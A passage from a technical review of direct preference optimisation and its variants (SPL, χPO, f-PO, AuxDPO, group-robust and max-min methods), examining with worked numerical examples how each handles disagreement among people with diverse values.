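Variety helps when a problem is hard and there are many attempts, since repeating a wrong solution is useless. On medium problems, standard DPO was better throughout. The best setting also depended on the problem collection and the sampling method. A global temperature of 1.2 was worse than standard DPO on hard GSM8K problems but best on the hard problems of MATH, a more difficult collection. The hard problems were only part of a sample of 200. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which excludes tokens far less likely than the most likely one, DPO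 did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

The two papers therefore report gains on GSM8K from moving a/b in opposite directions. They started from cross-entropy weights that differ by a factor of ten, and Omura and colleagues didn't restrict their test to hard problems. For coding, they too found that an a/b of 1.1 did better with more than 100 attempts. The best amount of entropy seems to depend on the task, on b and on how many answers the developer plans to sample.

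SPL's broadest test used 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, with 16 answers to each. Slocum and colleagues paired three measures of quality with three measures of variety, and SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with token temperature on all nine pairs. On six of them, it beat every sampling method they tried, including min-p. They kept b at 0.1 throughout and didn't compare SPL with standard DPO at a higher β. The two methods would have the same optimum if the reference model were uniform, so that comparison would have shown how much of the benefit comes from splitting the weights.

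They also tested political opinions, which relate more closely to diverse values. Each model wrote 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, and GPT-4o mini rated how far each response agreed with the statement. The ratings varied more for SPL at a global temperature of 2 than for standard DPO, and about as much as for DPO at a token temperature of 1.4.

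This shows a wider spread of stances, but the test didn't compare that spread with the opinions of any population. GPT-4o mini's ratings are also imperfect, since it scored one largely garbled DPO response as strong agreement. SPL's calibration results are a little more direct, but they come from multiple-choice questions with known answers, which questions about people's values don't have. Training at higher global temperatures made the models' confidence match their accuracy better, and accuracy stayed about the same as DPO's.

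### When the comparisons are too thin

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change the penalty to prevent over-optimisation, in which a model's estimated reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of its answers falls. This happens when the policy moves towards answers that the comparisons barely cover. For example, an answer that wins its only two comparisons by luck will have too high an estimated reward, and the policy will give it too often.

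Huang and colleagues measure the risk with a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = average of the probability ratio u over answers from the policy.

The reference model has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 1% has a coefficient of 100. If the compared answers come from the reference model, only about one in 100 is that answer, so estimating its reward well takes a lot of data. The reverse KL of this policy is only 4.6. For an answer with a reference probability of 0.01%, the coefficient is 10,000 and the reverse KL is 9.2, so a hundredfold increase in the coefficient only doubles the reverse KL penalty.

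The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)², equals (C(π) − 1)/2 and so penalises poor coverage directly. Since it fails f-DPO's condition on its own, Huang and colleagues add the reverse KL to it:

f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u, with slope f'(u) = u + log u.

χPO replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with u + log u, where u is the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. It also limits the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range, so that one extreme ratio can't dominate the loss.

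For an answer that has become much more common, the term u dominates and heavily penalises further increases. If rewards range from 0 to R, χPO's optimum raises an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for standard DPO. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 11 for χPO and 22,000 for DPO. For an answer that has become rare, the logarithm dominates, so a losing answer's probability can still shrink exponentially under both methods.

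In the 60–40 case with an even reference model and β = 0.1, χPO gives A about 91.6% of the time and B 8.4%, compared with 1.7% for B under standard DPO. B's larger share mostly reflects a stronger penalty rather than better treatment of the minority. Near u = 1 the combined penalty has twice the curvature of the reverse KL, and standard DPO with twice the β would give B 11.6% of the time. With a 90–10 split, χPO gives the minority's answer less than 0.0001% of the time.

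Strong limits on increases in probability can also keep a view underrepresented if the reference model rarely produces it. If 60% of people prefer A but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time, standard DPO raises that share to 86.5%, while χPO raises it only to 33%. χPO's limit is sensible if the preference estimate rests on little data, but less helpful if the estimate is reliable and the reference model is biased.

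### What the guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons and a suitable β, the average true reward of χPO's policy falls short of any other policy π' by at most an amount proportional to

√(C(π')/n),

with high probability. χPO can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if other parts of the data are thin. The known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coverage of any policy the model could represent.

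The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one true reward of limited range.
- The compared answers come from the reference model.
- The language model can represent the optimal policy for the combined penalty.
- The differences between implicit rewards stay within a known bound.

The best β also depends on the coverage of the policy π', which a developer wouldn't know. Another choice of β covers all policies at once but gives a weaker bound, with C(π') outside the square root. The constant in front grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the result shows how the data requirement scales rather than how many comparisons a real project needs.

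The first assumption rules out much of the disagreement discussed earlier. Huang and colleagues also studied preferences that no single reward can represent, such as the cycle of three groups. They proved that, for such preferences, no method can achieve a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of one policy. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee, but it requires a stronger condition on the data.

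The second assumption also matters in practice, because many datasets contain answers from other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), an independent study that proposes a rival method called PEPO, tested this in a small simulation with one prompt and three possible answers. When the compared answers came from the reference model and covered the best answer well, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. When the data came from a different distribution, DPO and χPO both failed, while PEPO still worked. χPO treated the estimate for an answer with a high reference probability as reliable, even though the data contained little information about that answer. It also discounted the correct high estimate for the best answer, and so chose a worse one.

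Other researchers have built on χPO. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts it to preference labels that are corrupted or altered to protect the labellers' privacy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same combined penalty in a method that learns from both ratings and comparisons of answers. Like χPO, both methods are meant to get reliable results from imperfect data, and neither changes the role of the single reward.

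### Distance from the ideal policy

In f-DPO and χPO, the divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method that Kim and colleagues later tested. Its divergence measures how far the policy is from the ideal policy π*.

| | Divergence as a penalty | Divergence as a measure of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | f-DPO, χPO | f-PO |
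| Distance of the policy from | The reference model | The ideal policy π* |
| Best value | A compromise with the reward | Zero |
| Effect of changing f | A different ideal policy | A different path to the same ideal policy |
| Choice that gives standard DPO | Reverse KL | Forward KL, KL(π*‖π) |

Han and colleagues call the divergence in the last cell "reverse KL", because they name the two directions the other way round. Nobody can compute the distance to π* over all possible answers, so they estimate it from the answers in each pair. Let s = σ(β log u(y_w) − β log u(y_l)) be the policy's predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. The target for s is 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the developer picks, and the loss is

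(1 − ε) · f(s/(1 − ε)) + ε · f((1 − s)/ε).

With f(u) = −log u and ε close to zero, this becomes DPO's loss. With f(u) = u log u, it becomes the loss of an earlier method, EXO. A positive ε also keeps the optimal reward gap finite for a pair with a single label.

Han and colleagues prove that every choice of f leads to π* if the model is flexible enough, training is perfect and the true rewards are known. But with ordinary labels from people who disagree, the choice of f changes the result. In the 60–40 case, 60% of the labels set a target of 1 − ε for A and the other 40% a target of ε. DPO's loss averages these targets to about 60%. EXO's loss averages their log-odds instead, so with ε = 1% the best prediction is 71%. At β = 0.1 and with an even reference model, this difference reduces B's share from 1.7% to about 0.01%. An α-divergence with α = 0.1, the version that did best in the experiments,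 gives nearly the same result as EXO. Recording the 60% share as the target would avoid this problem, because every f would then give the same prediction.

Han and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They compared the methods by win rate, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

| | HH-RLHF, wins against SFT model | HH-RLHF, wins against preferred answers | TL;DR, wins against SFT model | TL;DR, wins against preferred answers |
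|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 37.0% | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO | 73.0% | 51.0% | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| f-PO | 80.5% | 56.0% | 84.0% | 61.5% |

Han and colleagues took the DPO and EXO figures from the EXO paper instead of rerunning those methods. When Kim and colleagues trained standard DPO themselves, its two HH-RLHF win rates were 13.5 and 11.5 points higher than those in the table, and changing the fit made little difference. A weak baseline may therefore explain much of f-PO's apparently large improvement over DPO.

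Han and colleagues also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and reported the best score on 16 of 20 measures. For these runs they replaced DPO's probability ratio with SimPO's scoring rule, which uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model, so SimPO is a fairer comparison than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judges answers to open-ended instructions, f-PO's length-corrected win rate averaged 1.4 percentage points higher than SimPO's, with α tuned for each setting. These scores measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and a model could improve them while giving only the majority's view.

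## In what sense DPO's features are limited

SPL, χPO and f-PO change how far the policy moves and along which path, but they still score an answer by the probabilities that language models assign to it. This is what Das and colleagues call limited features, and their objection runs together several claims that need separate tests:

- DPO can represent only some of the rewards that people might have.
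- A real language model is too rigid to match those rewards.
- The loss compares strings of words, so answers with the same meaning don't share credit.
- The data describe the answers but not the people who chose between them.

The lack of information about people is the limit that bears most directly on diverse values, and the only one that better features of the text can't remove.

### Any reward, if the policy is free

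In a simple example, three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. With β = 1, DPO's score for an answer is log u, where u is the policy's probability of giving that answer divided by the reference model's. No policy has scores of exactly 0, 1 and 0.5, because the values of u would be 1, 2.72 and 1.65. These average 1.79 under the reference model, but probability ratios must average 1.

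This doesn't matter, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Subtracting log 1.79 = 0.58 from each reward gives −0.58, 0.42 and −0.08. A policy that gives A 18.6% of the time, B 50.6% and C 30.7% has these implicit rewards and predicts every comparison correctly.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability.

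Most of the proof comes from the derivation of DPO, which shows that if π* is the optimal policy for a reward r, then β log(π*/π_ref) differs from r only by a term that depends on the prompt, so it belongs to the same class as r. It is the only member of that class with this form, because the policy in any other would equal π* multiplied by a factor that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Since the probabilities of both policies add up to 1, that factor must be 1.

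A policy that can adjust every answer's probability separately can therefore represent everything that a separate Bradley–Terry reward model can, so the claim that DPO can represent only some rewards is false for such a policy. Neither the policy nor the reward model can represent a cycle of majority preferences or two groups with opposite rewards.

### A policy with too few parameters

No language model has that freedom. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, while a model with ten billion parameters has only 10¹⁰ numbers to adjust. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses what DPO does under this restriction.

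They picture all possible reward functions as points in a space with one dimension for each pair of a prompt and an answer. The implicit rewards that a given model can produce form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the model has parameters. The true reward will usually lie off the surface. With unlimited data, DPO finds the point on the surface that minimises

Σ n(y, y') · KL(true win probability ‖ predicted win probability),

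where the sum runs over pairs of answers and n(y, y') is the number of times the data compare y with y'. If the true reward lies on the surface, the minimum is zero and the counts make no difference. If it lies off the surface, the policy can't fit every pair, and the pairs that appear most often determine which errors it makes.

A policy with one parameter, θ, shows the effect. A, B and C have feature values 0, 1 and 2, and each answer's probability is proportional to exp(θ · feature). The true rewards are still 0, 1 and 0.5. Each answer's implicit reward now exceeds the previous answer's by θ, so the probabilities can only rise or fall steadily from A to C, and B, the best answer, can never be the most likely.

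If the data compare only A and B, DPO sets θ to the difference between their rewards, which is 1. If the data compare only B and C, θ is −0.5. The table also shows what RLHF would do with the same restricted policy and the true rewards.

| Method and data | θ | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.50 |
| DPO, only A and B compared | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 0.58 |
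| DPO, only B and C compared | −0.5 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.40 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.24 | 25.8% | 32.7% | 41.5% | 0.53 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.20 | 26.9% | 32.9% | 40.2% | 0.53 |
| Optimum for an unrestricted policy | – | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 0.66 |

When people compare only B and C, they correctly prefer B, but DPO training still makes the worst answer, A, the most likely and lowers the average reward below that of the reference model. RLHF with the true rewards can't do this, however restricted the policy is, because staying at the reference model incurs no penalty and so always scores better than a policy with a lower average reward.

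Using a different divergence would not change the outcome for B. The slope f' increases with u for every convex penalty, so the implicit rewards would still rise or fall steadily from A to C.

The example uses data that leave out some pairs of answers, but Gopalan and colleagues show that the same failure can occur when the data include every pair. In their example, the second-best answer is compared with the worst far more often than any other pair is compared. DPO then makes the second-best answer more likely and the best one less likely, and the average reward falls. The reference model gives all three answers equally often, so good coverage of the answers doesn't prevent the failure. If the two best answers are compared most often instead, DPO moves the model in the right direction.

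The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore affect the result even if everybody has the same preferences. This dependence comes from the rigidity of the model, whereas a similar weakness in the Borda count comes from disagreement between people.

### The AuxDPO remedy

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. The loss for a pair becomes

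−log σ(β log u(y_w) − β log u(y_l) + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)).

If δ were unrestricted, its values could account for all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only changes to the reward that would not change RLHF's policy, at least when that policy stays close to the reference model. In the example with three answers, this means A and C must have the same δ. The true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 can then be split as follows.

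| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × feature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| δ | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The sum fits every comparison exactly, so θ = 0.25 is the best value however often each pair appears. It is close to RLHF's 0.20, and the two values converge as β grows. The data must still include enough different pairs to determine θ. If people compared only A and B, any values of θ and B's δ that add up to 1 would fit equally well.

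Tests of AuxDPO used three small open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each model rated the better of two answers higher. There were two benchmarks, and the models were trained either on part of the benchmark or on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO produced higher accuracy than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. In one of them, DPO lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 8%, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

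They also had Llama 3.1 8B write answers to MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions. DPOP, shown in the table, is a variant of DPO that penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability.

| Method | Correct after training on UltraFeedback | Correct after training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The starting model's accuracy was 25.4%. DPO on UltraFeedback raised accuracy slightly overall but lowered it in several subjects, including law, where it fell from 27.3% to 23.6%.

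These are large improvements, but it isn't clear that the geometry explains them. A model may have too few parameters to fit the rewards of every possible answer but enough to fit those of the answers in its training data. A dataset with 60,000 pairs contains at most 120,000 answers, far fewer than the 8 billion parameters of the largest model in the test. If the gradients of these answers' log-probabilities are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), small changes to the weights can produce any set of implicit rewards for them. DPO then has no misfit on the training pairs for AuxDPO to correct, and the only δ that satisfies AuxDPO's constraint exactly is zero.

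For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty computed on each batch, which allows values of δ that the constraint would rule out. Some of the benefit may therefore come from δ absorbing part of each label, which would make the training gentler. Their own explanation fits better with the results for fewer trainable parameters, where AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter inside it.

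The analysis also assumes that β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, where the surface of implicit rewards can be treated as flat. DPO's usual value of 0.1 may be too small. The MMLU-Pro questions have correct answers, so the results on them are not evidence about preferences that differ between people.

### When RLHF and DPO give different policies

RLHF did better than DPO in some rows of the example because it was given the true rewards. In practice it has to learn them with a reward model, which may also be too rigid. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judge a policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward.

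| | Reward model can match the true reward | Reward model can't match it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can match the optimum | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't match the optimum | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

If neither the reward model nor the policy is flexible enough, but both can represent the same rewards, RLHF and DPO give the same policy. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can then do better than both. When only the policy isn't flexible enough, online DPO doesn't always close the gap with RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate RLHF's objective.

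Shi and colleagues use an example to prove that RLHF can be strictly better than DPO, and the example also bears on variety. Two equally good answers have features 0 and 2, and a bad answer has feature 1. No value of θ makes both good answers more likely than the bad one. With equal numbers of comparisons, the effects that would raise and lower θ cancel, so DPO stays at the reference model and gives each answer a third of the time, whatever β is.

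RLHF can make the bad answer rare by moving θ far in either direction. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives one of the good answers more than 99.9% of the time and almost never gives the other, although people like both equally. This policy is better by average reward, but if the two good answers expressed different values, it would effectively drop one of those values.

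The pattern in the table comes from a small experiment in which Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, on a safety dataset. They treated an existing reward model as the source of true rewards and restricted a model by freezing some of its layers. RLHF beat online DPO when it had the true rewards and a restricted policy, but lost when it had a restricted reward model and a full policy. It also lost when both models were restricted, presumably because its reward model was the weaker of the two. They repeated each run only three times.

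### Credit for the same meaning

The DPO loss treats an answer as a specific string. "I'd keep this to myself for now" and "Don't tell your manager yet" give nearly the same advice, but if a labeller prefers the first to some other answer, the loss contains a term for the first and none for the second. A policy with a separate probability for every string would learn nothing about the second from this comparison.

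In a neural network, the two sentences depend on the same weights, so training on one also changes the other. Write g(y) for the gradient of log π(y), a vector with one entry for each parameter. A small training step on a preference pair changes the log-probability of any other answer y' by an amount proportional to

g(y') · (g(y_w) − g(y_l)).

The dot stands for an inner product, so the formula measures how similar y' is to the chosen answer and subtracts how similar it is to the rejected one. A function that measures similarity in this way is called a kernel, so standard DPO already has one, with billions of features. These features describe how the model produces each token of an answer, and may not reflect what the answer means. For example, "Tell your manager now" and "Don't tell your manager now" share most of their words but give opposite advice.

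A separate reward model, by contrast, usually computes a score by applying one linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole answer, so answers with similar representations get similar rewards. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares the two kinds of reward using the same language model, data and loss, so that only the way of computing the reward differs. Implicit rewards tended to generalise worse, especially on data unlike the training set, such as text with different wording, but often on similar data too. The study's main explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on superficial cues in the tokens.

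Shi and colleagues give another reason, which has to do with the amount of data. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. At the optimum, the implicit reward of a partial answer depends on

β · log(average of exp(reward/β) over the ways the reference model would finish the answer).

An opening's soft value is β log E[exp(r/β)], where r is the reward of the finished answer and the expectation is over the reference model's completions. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a good completion and 0 for a bad one, the soft value is 0.93 if the reference model completes the opening well half of the time, and 0.77 if it does so only 10% of the time. The policy has to learn this difference, even though the rewards of the finished answers are the same in both cases.

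This can turn a simple reward into a complicated target. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, where the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this simplicity has an error of roughly (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is roughly d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constant factors. They also trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs of answers labelled by which was better or safer, and the explicit reward did better as the data became scarcer.

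The two papers differ over what makes implicit rewards weak. Shi and colleagues stress that a policy has a harder target to learn than a reward model does, and they cite earlier work that attributes the problem to tasks where producing a good answer is harder than recognising one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* challenges one explanation, that implicit reward models struggle with such tasks because the same model can both generate answers and verify them. The statistical disadvantage and the dependence on superficial cues could both be real.

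The complaint about meaning is therefore partly right. The loss has no measure of meaning, and the one the network supplies generalises less well than an explicit reward model's. It still generalises to some extent, since in the DPO runs of Dierking and colleagues the favoured view spread to topics outside the training data, so training affected more than the wording of individual answers.

Two-stage RLHF can gain more from a reward model that generalises better, because the reward model scores new answers during training, including wordings that nobody compared. Ordinary DPO doesn't score new answers during training.

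Better generalisation across paraphrases would not necessarily help people with minority views, because it applies the aggregated preferences to more answers without changing whose preferences they reflect. If the data favour the majority's advice, a method that generalises this way will make every wording of the minority's advice less likely, while one that doesn't may leave some of those wordings close to their original probability.

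### The missing person

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, uses a common model of rewards that differ between people. The reward that person i assigns to an answer y is

r_i(x, y) = w_i · φ(x, y).

The vector φ contains features of the answer, which are the same for everyone, and w_i contains the weights that person i gives them. A network can compute any φ from a preference pair, but it can't compute w_i, because nothing in the prompt or the two answers depends on i.

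For the question about the manager, let the features be openness and caution. Answer A advises telling the manager and has the features (1, 0), while answer B advises waiting and has the features (0, 1). Suppose 60% of people value openness, with weights (3, 0), and 40% value caution, with weights (0, 3). The first group then picks A 95.3% of the time and the second group picks it 4.7% of the time, so A is chosen in 59.1% of comparisons overall.

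| What the model can use | Predicted chance that A wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% | 0.693 |
| The best possible features of the text | 59.1% | 0.677 |
| The text and the person's weights | 95.3% or 4.7% | 0.191 |

In this example, the features of the text describe exactly what people care about, yet predictions based on them are barely better than guessing. Any transformation of the two answers gives the same result for everyone who compares them, so the model must make the same prediction for both groups. The best such prediction is the overall share of 59.1%, and a kernel, an embedding or a larger network can at most bring the model's prediction closer to that number.

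The text sometimes reveals something about the person. A user may write that loyalty matters more to them than money, and since the policy depends on the prompt, DPO can learn to answer such users differently. But the labeller who compares the answers is often not the user who wrote the prompt, and many prompts give no hint of anyone's values. A developer could add a description of the labeller to the input, or an ID that links each labeller's choices, but either would be new data rather than a transformation of the existing text.

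Knowing who made each choice is not always enough either. Kang proves that personalised learning reaches the best possible rates only if the population is diverse enough that people's weights together cover every direction in the feature space that could change which answer is best for someone. If almost nobody in the data cared about caution, for example, a model could learn little from their choices about how cautious an answer is.

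When the condition holds, even a simple learner's total loss from recommending wrong answers stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, the loss grows at least logarithmically over time for a broad class of learners. The proof assumes a fixed set of users, each with one clearly best answer. Kang offers the condition as a possible explanation for why some experiments found that personalised methods beat ordinary ones, while others found that ordinary methods often did as well or better.

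## Learning several sets of preferences instead of one

A developer who wants a model to reflect more than one set of preferences must decide how to treat people who disagree, whichever divergence the loss uses. In the earlier question about the job search, 60% of people value openness and 40% value caution. Answer A advises telling the manager, B advises waiting, and a new answer, C, gives the case for each. Suppose the rewards are as follows.

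| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open group (60%) | 3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Cautious group (40%) | 0 | 3 | 1.7 |

The next table compares several policies. The DPO rows assume β = 0.1, an even reference model and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of answers. The other rows ignore the penalty.

| Policy | A | B | C | Open group's reward | Cautious group's reward | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
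| Highest average reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Standard DPO | 70% | 1% | 29% | 2.59 | 0.53 | 1.76 |
| Proportional to first choices | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| DPO, groups weighted equally | 19% | 19% | 62% | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Best for the worse-off group | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Maximising the average picks A and leaves 40% of people with an answer they don't value at all. Protecting the worse-off group picks C, but it would still pick C if the cautious group were one person in a thousand and everyone else lost 1.3 points. Proportional treatment gives everybody their favourite answer some of the time, but here it has the lowest average.

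Choosing between these policies is a moral decision. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, so a developer who picks a loss makes this decision even without considering it. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, even the common practice of taking a majority vote on each pair before training replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. The survey concludes that such questions "cannot be resolved within the training objective alone".

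### Groups that the data identify

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train against whichever group has the highest loss. Every comparison carries a group label, which the developer also adds to the prompt as a number or a description. The policy should minimise

max over groups g of (average DPO loss on the pairs from group g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group during training. After each sampled pair, it raises the weight of that pair's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and takes a DPO step proportional to the group's weight. Small groups supply fewer pairs, so the algorithm also corrects for group size to keep them from losing influence.

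Because the prompt includes the group label, the policy can answer each group differently. If it could adjust every probability separately, ordinary DPO would reach each group's optimum. Consistent with this, Ramesh and colleagues show that making the RLHF objective robust in this way doesn't change its optimal policy. The robust loss matters when the model is not flexible enough, or not trained long enough, to fit every group, because it then determines how the remaining errors are divided among the groups.

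The first test of the method used synthetic data with two groups and 300 comparisons. The method reduced the worst group's loss both when the groups differed in size and when they differed in how hard their preferences were to learn. Reweighting by size alone had no effect when the groups were the same size.

The language-model test of group-robust IPO used Gemma-2B and GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. It included between 309 and 712 questions for each of five countries, Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, group-robust IPO improved the worst group's loss and accuracy compared with ordinary IPO and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. The two groups that gained the most weight were already the worst before preference training. If the group numbers follow the order in which the countries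 are listed, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so a small sample can't be the whole explanation.

The test treats each country as having a single set of preferences. In every pair, the winning answer was the country's most popular option and the losing answer was another option picked at random, so a view held by 40% of Egyptians never won if another option was more popular. Dividing people into smaller groups would reduce this problem but leave less data for each group.

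Group labels also reduce privacy. Labellers must disclose their group during data collection, and a deployed model can use the label in its prompt only if the user's group is known. Many people wouldn't want a chatbot to ask about their religion or ethnicity, let alone guess it. Ramesh and colleagues also note that the method offers no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that protecting the worst group can lower average performance. They describe a version with a parameter, set by the developer, that balances the worst group's performance against the average.

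### One policy that several groups share

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for a single policy that doesn't need to know the user's group. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with one reward. It assumes that rewards are linear in a set of features whose size is at most D. If a group supplies a share η of the comparisons, the parameters of the shared reward differ from those of the group's own reward by at least

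ε(1 − η)/(4D).

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, it is the total variation distance between their preferences. The proof shows that the resulting policy falls short of one tailored to the group by an amount that grows with the square of the difference in rewards and with 1/β².

Small and unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed shortfall, but the majority has one too. The result compares the shared policy with a policy tailored to each group. When the tailored policies differ, no single policy can match both, so the max-min policy also has a shortfall. The theorem gives a reason to doubt a single reward, but it doesn't favour the max-min rule over other ways of sharing out the losses.

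MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and uses PPO to update the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual reverse KL penalty. If the groups are unknown, the method assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. The data must therefore record which comparisons came from the same person, but need not include that person's demographic group.

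In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated labellers preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. RLHF with one reward produced positive reviews and ignored length. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an improvement, but the test was easy because a single review can satisfy both groups.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated labellers from three pairs of groups. The clustering sorted all the labellers correctly after four rounds. The next table gives each model's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 according to each group's preferences. In the last row, the first group in each pair had ten times as many labellers as the second.

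| Method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The minority does 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward model trained on lopsided data. However, the clustering run drew equal numbers of labellers from each group, so the middle row seems the fairer comparison. There the differences range from 1 to 8 points, while the standard error with 50 prompts is about 7 points. Much of the apparent benefit could come from balancing the data, which a developer who knows the groups can do without a second reward model.

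The groups also seem to have agreed fairly often. With equal numbers of labellers, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. If the groups had always disagreed about the same pairs, those figures would have added up to 100%. When one group's labellers outnumbered the other's 10 to 1, the model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's.

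### Who counts as worst off

Protecting the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, which preference data only partly allow. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B. The open group gives them rewards of 3 and 0, and the cautious group gives them 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the max-min policy gives A 25% of the time, and both groups get an average reward of 0.75. Adding 2 to both of the cautious group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between rewards. But the max-min policy now gives A 75% of the time. A developer who uses max-min with learned rewards therefore has to choose a zero point for each group, which the comparisons don't determine.

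*Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) avoids this problem by using regret, the difference between the average reward a group would get from its own best policy and the average reward it gets from the shared one. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its regret. In the example with two answers, the policy that minimises the larger regret gives A 75% of the time under both sets of numbers.

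Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards. The cautious group's reward difference of 1 means that its members choose B 73% of the time, while the open group's difference of 3 means that its members choose A 95% of the time. The cautious group may care less about the question, or it may care just as much and choose less consistently, but regret is calculated the same way in both cases.

The DPO loss that Ramesh and colleagues use as their measure has a different weakness. For example, one of two equally large groups might pick A 95% of the time, while members of the other don't care and pick at random. Without group labels in the prompt, ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 would give A almost always, which suits the first group without harming the second. But the indifferent group's loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the policy predicts 50%. Any move towards A raises that loss, so minimising the worst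 group's loss would keep the policy at the reference model. Putting the label in the prompt solves this problem for a flexible policy. Even then, a group with random preferences keeps a high loss and so gets more weight in training, although there is nothing more to learn from its choices.

### Finding the groups from people's choices

Chidambaram and colleagues don't assume that anyone knows the groups. Their method, EM-DPO, uses expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical technique for data that come from a mixture of unknown types. It starts with K copies of the SFT model, one for each assumed type, and alternates between two steps:

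- For each labeller, estimate the probability of belonging to each type from how well each copy predicts all of that labeller's choices, and from how common the type is.
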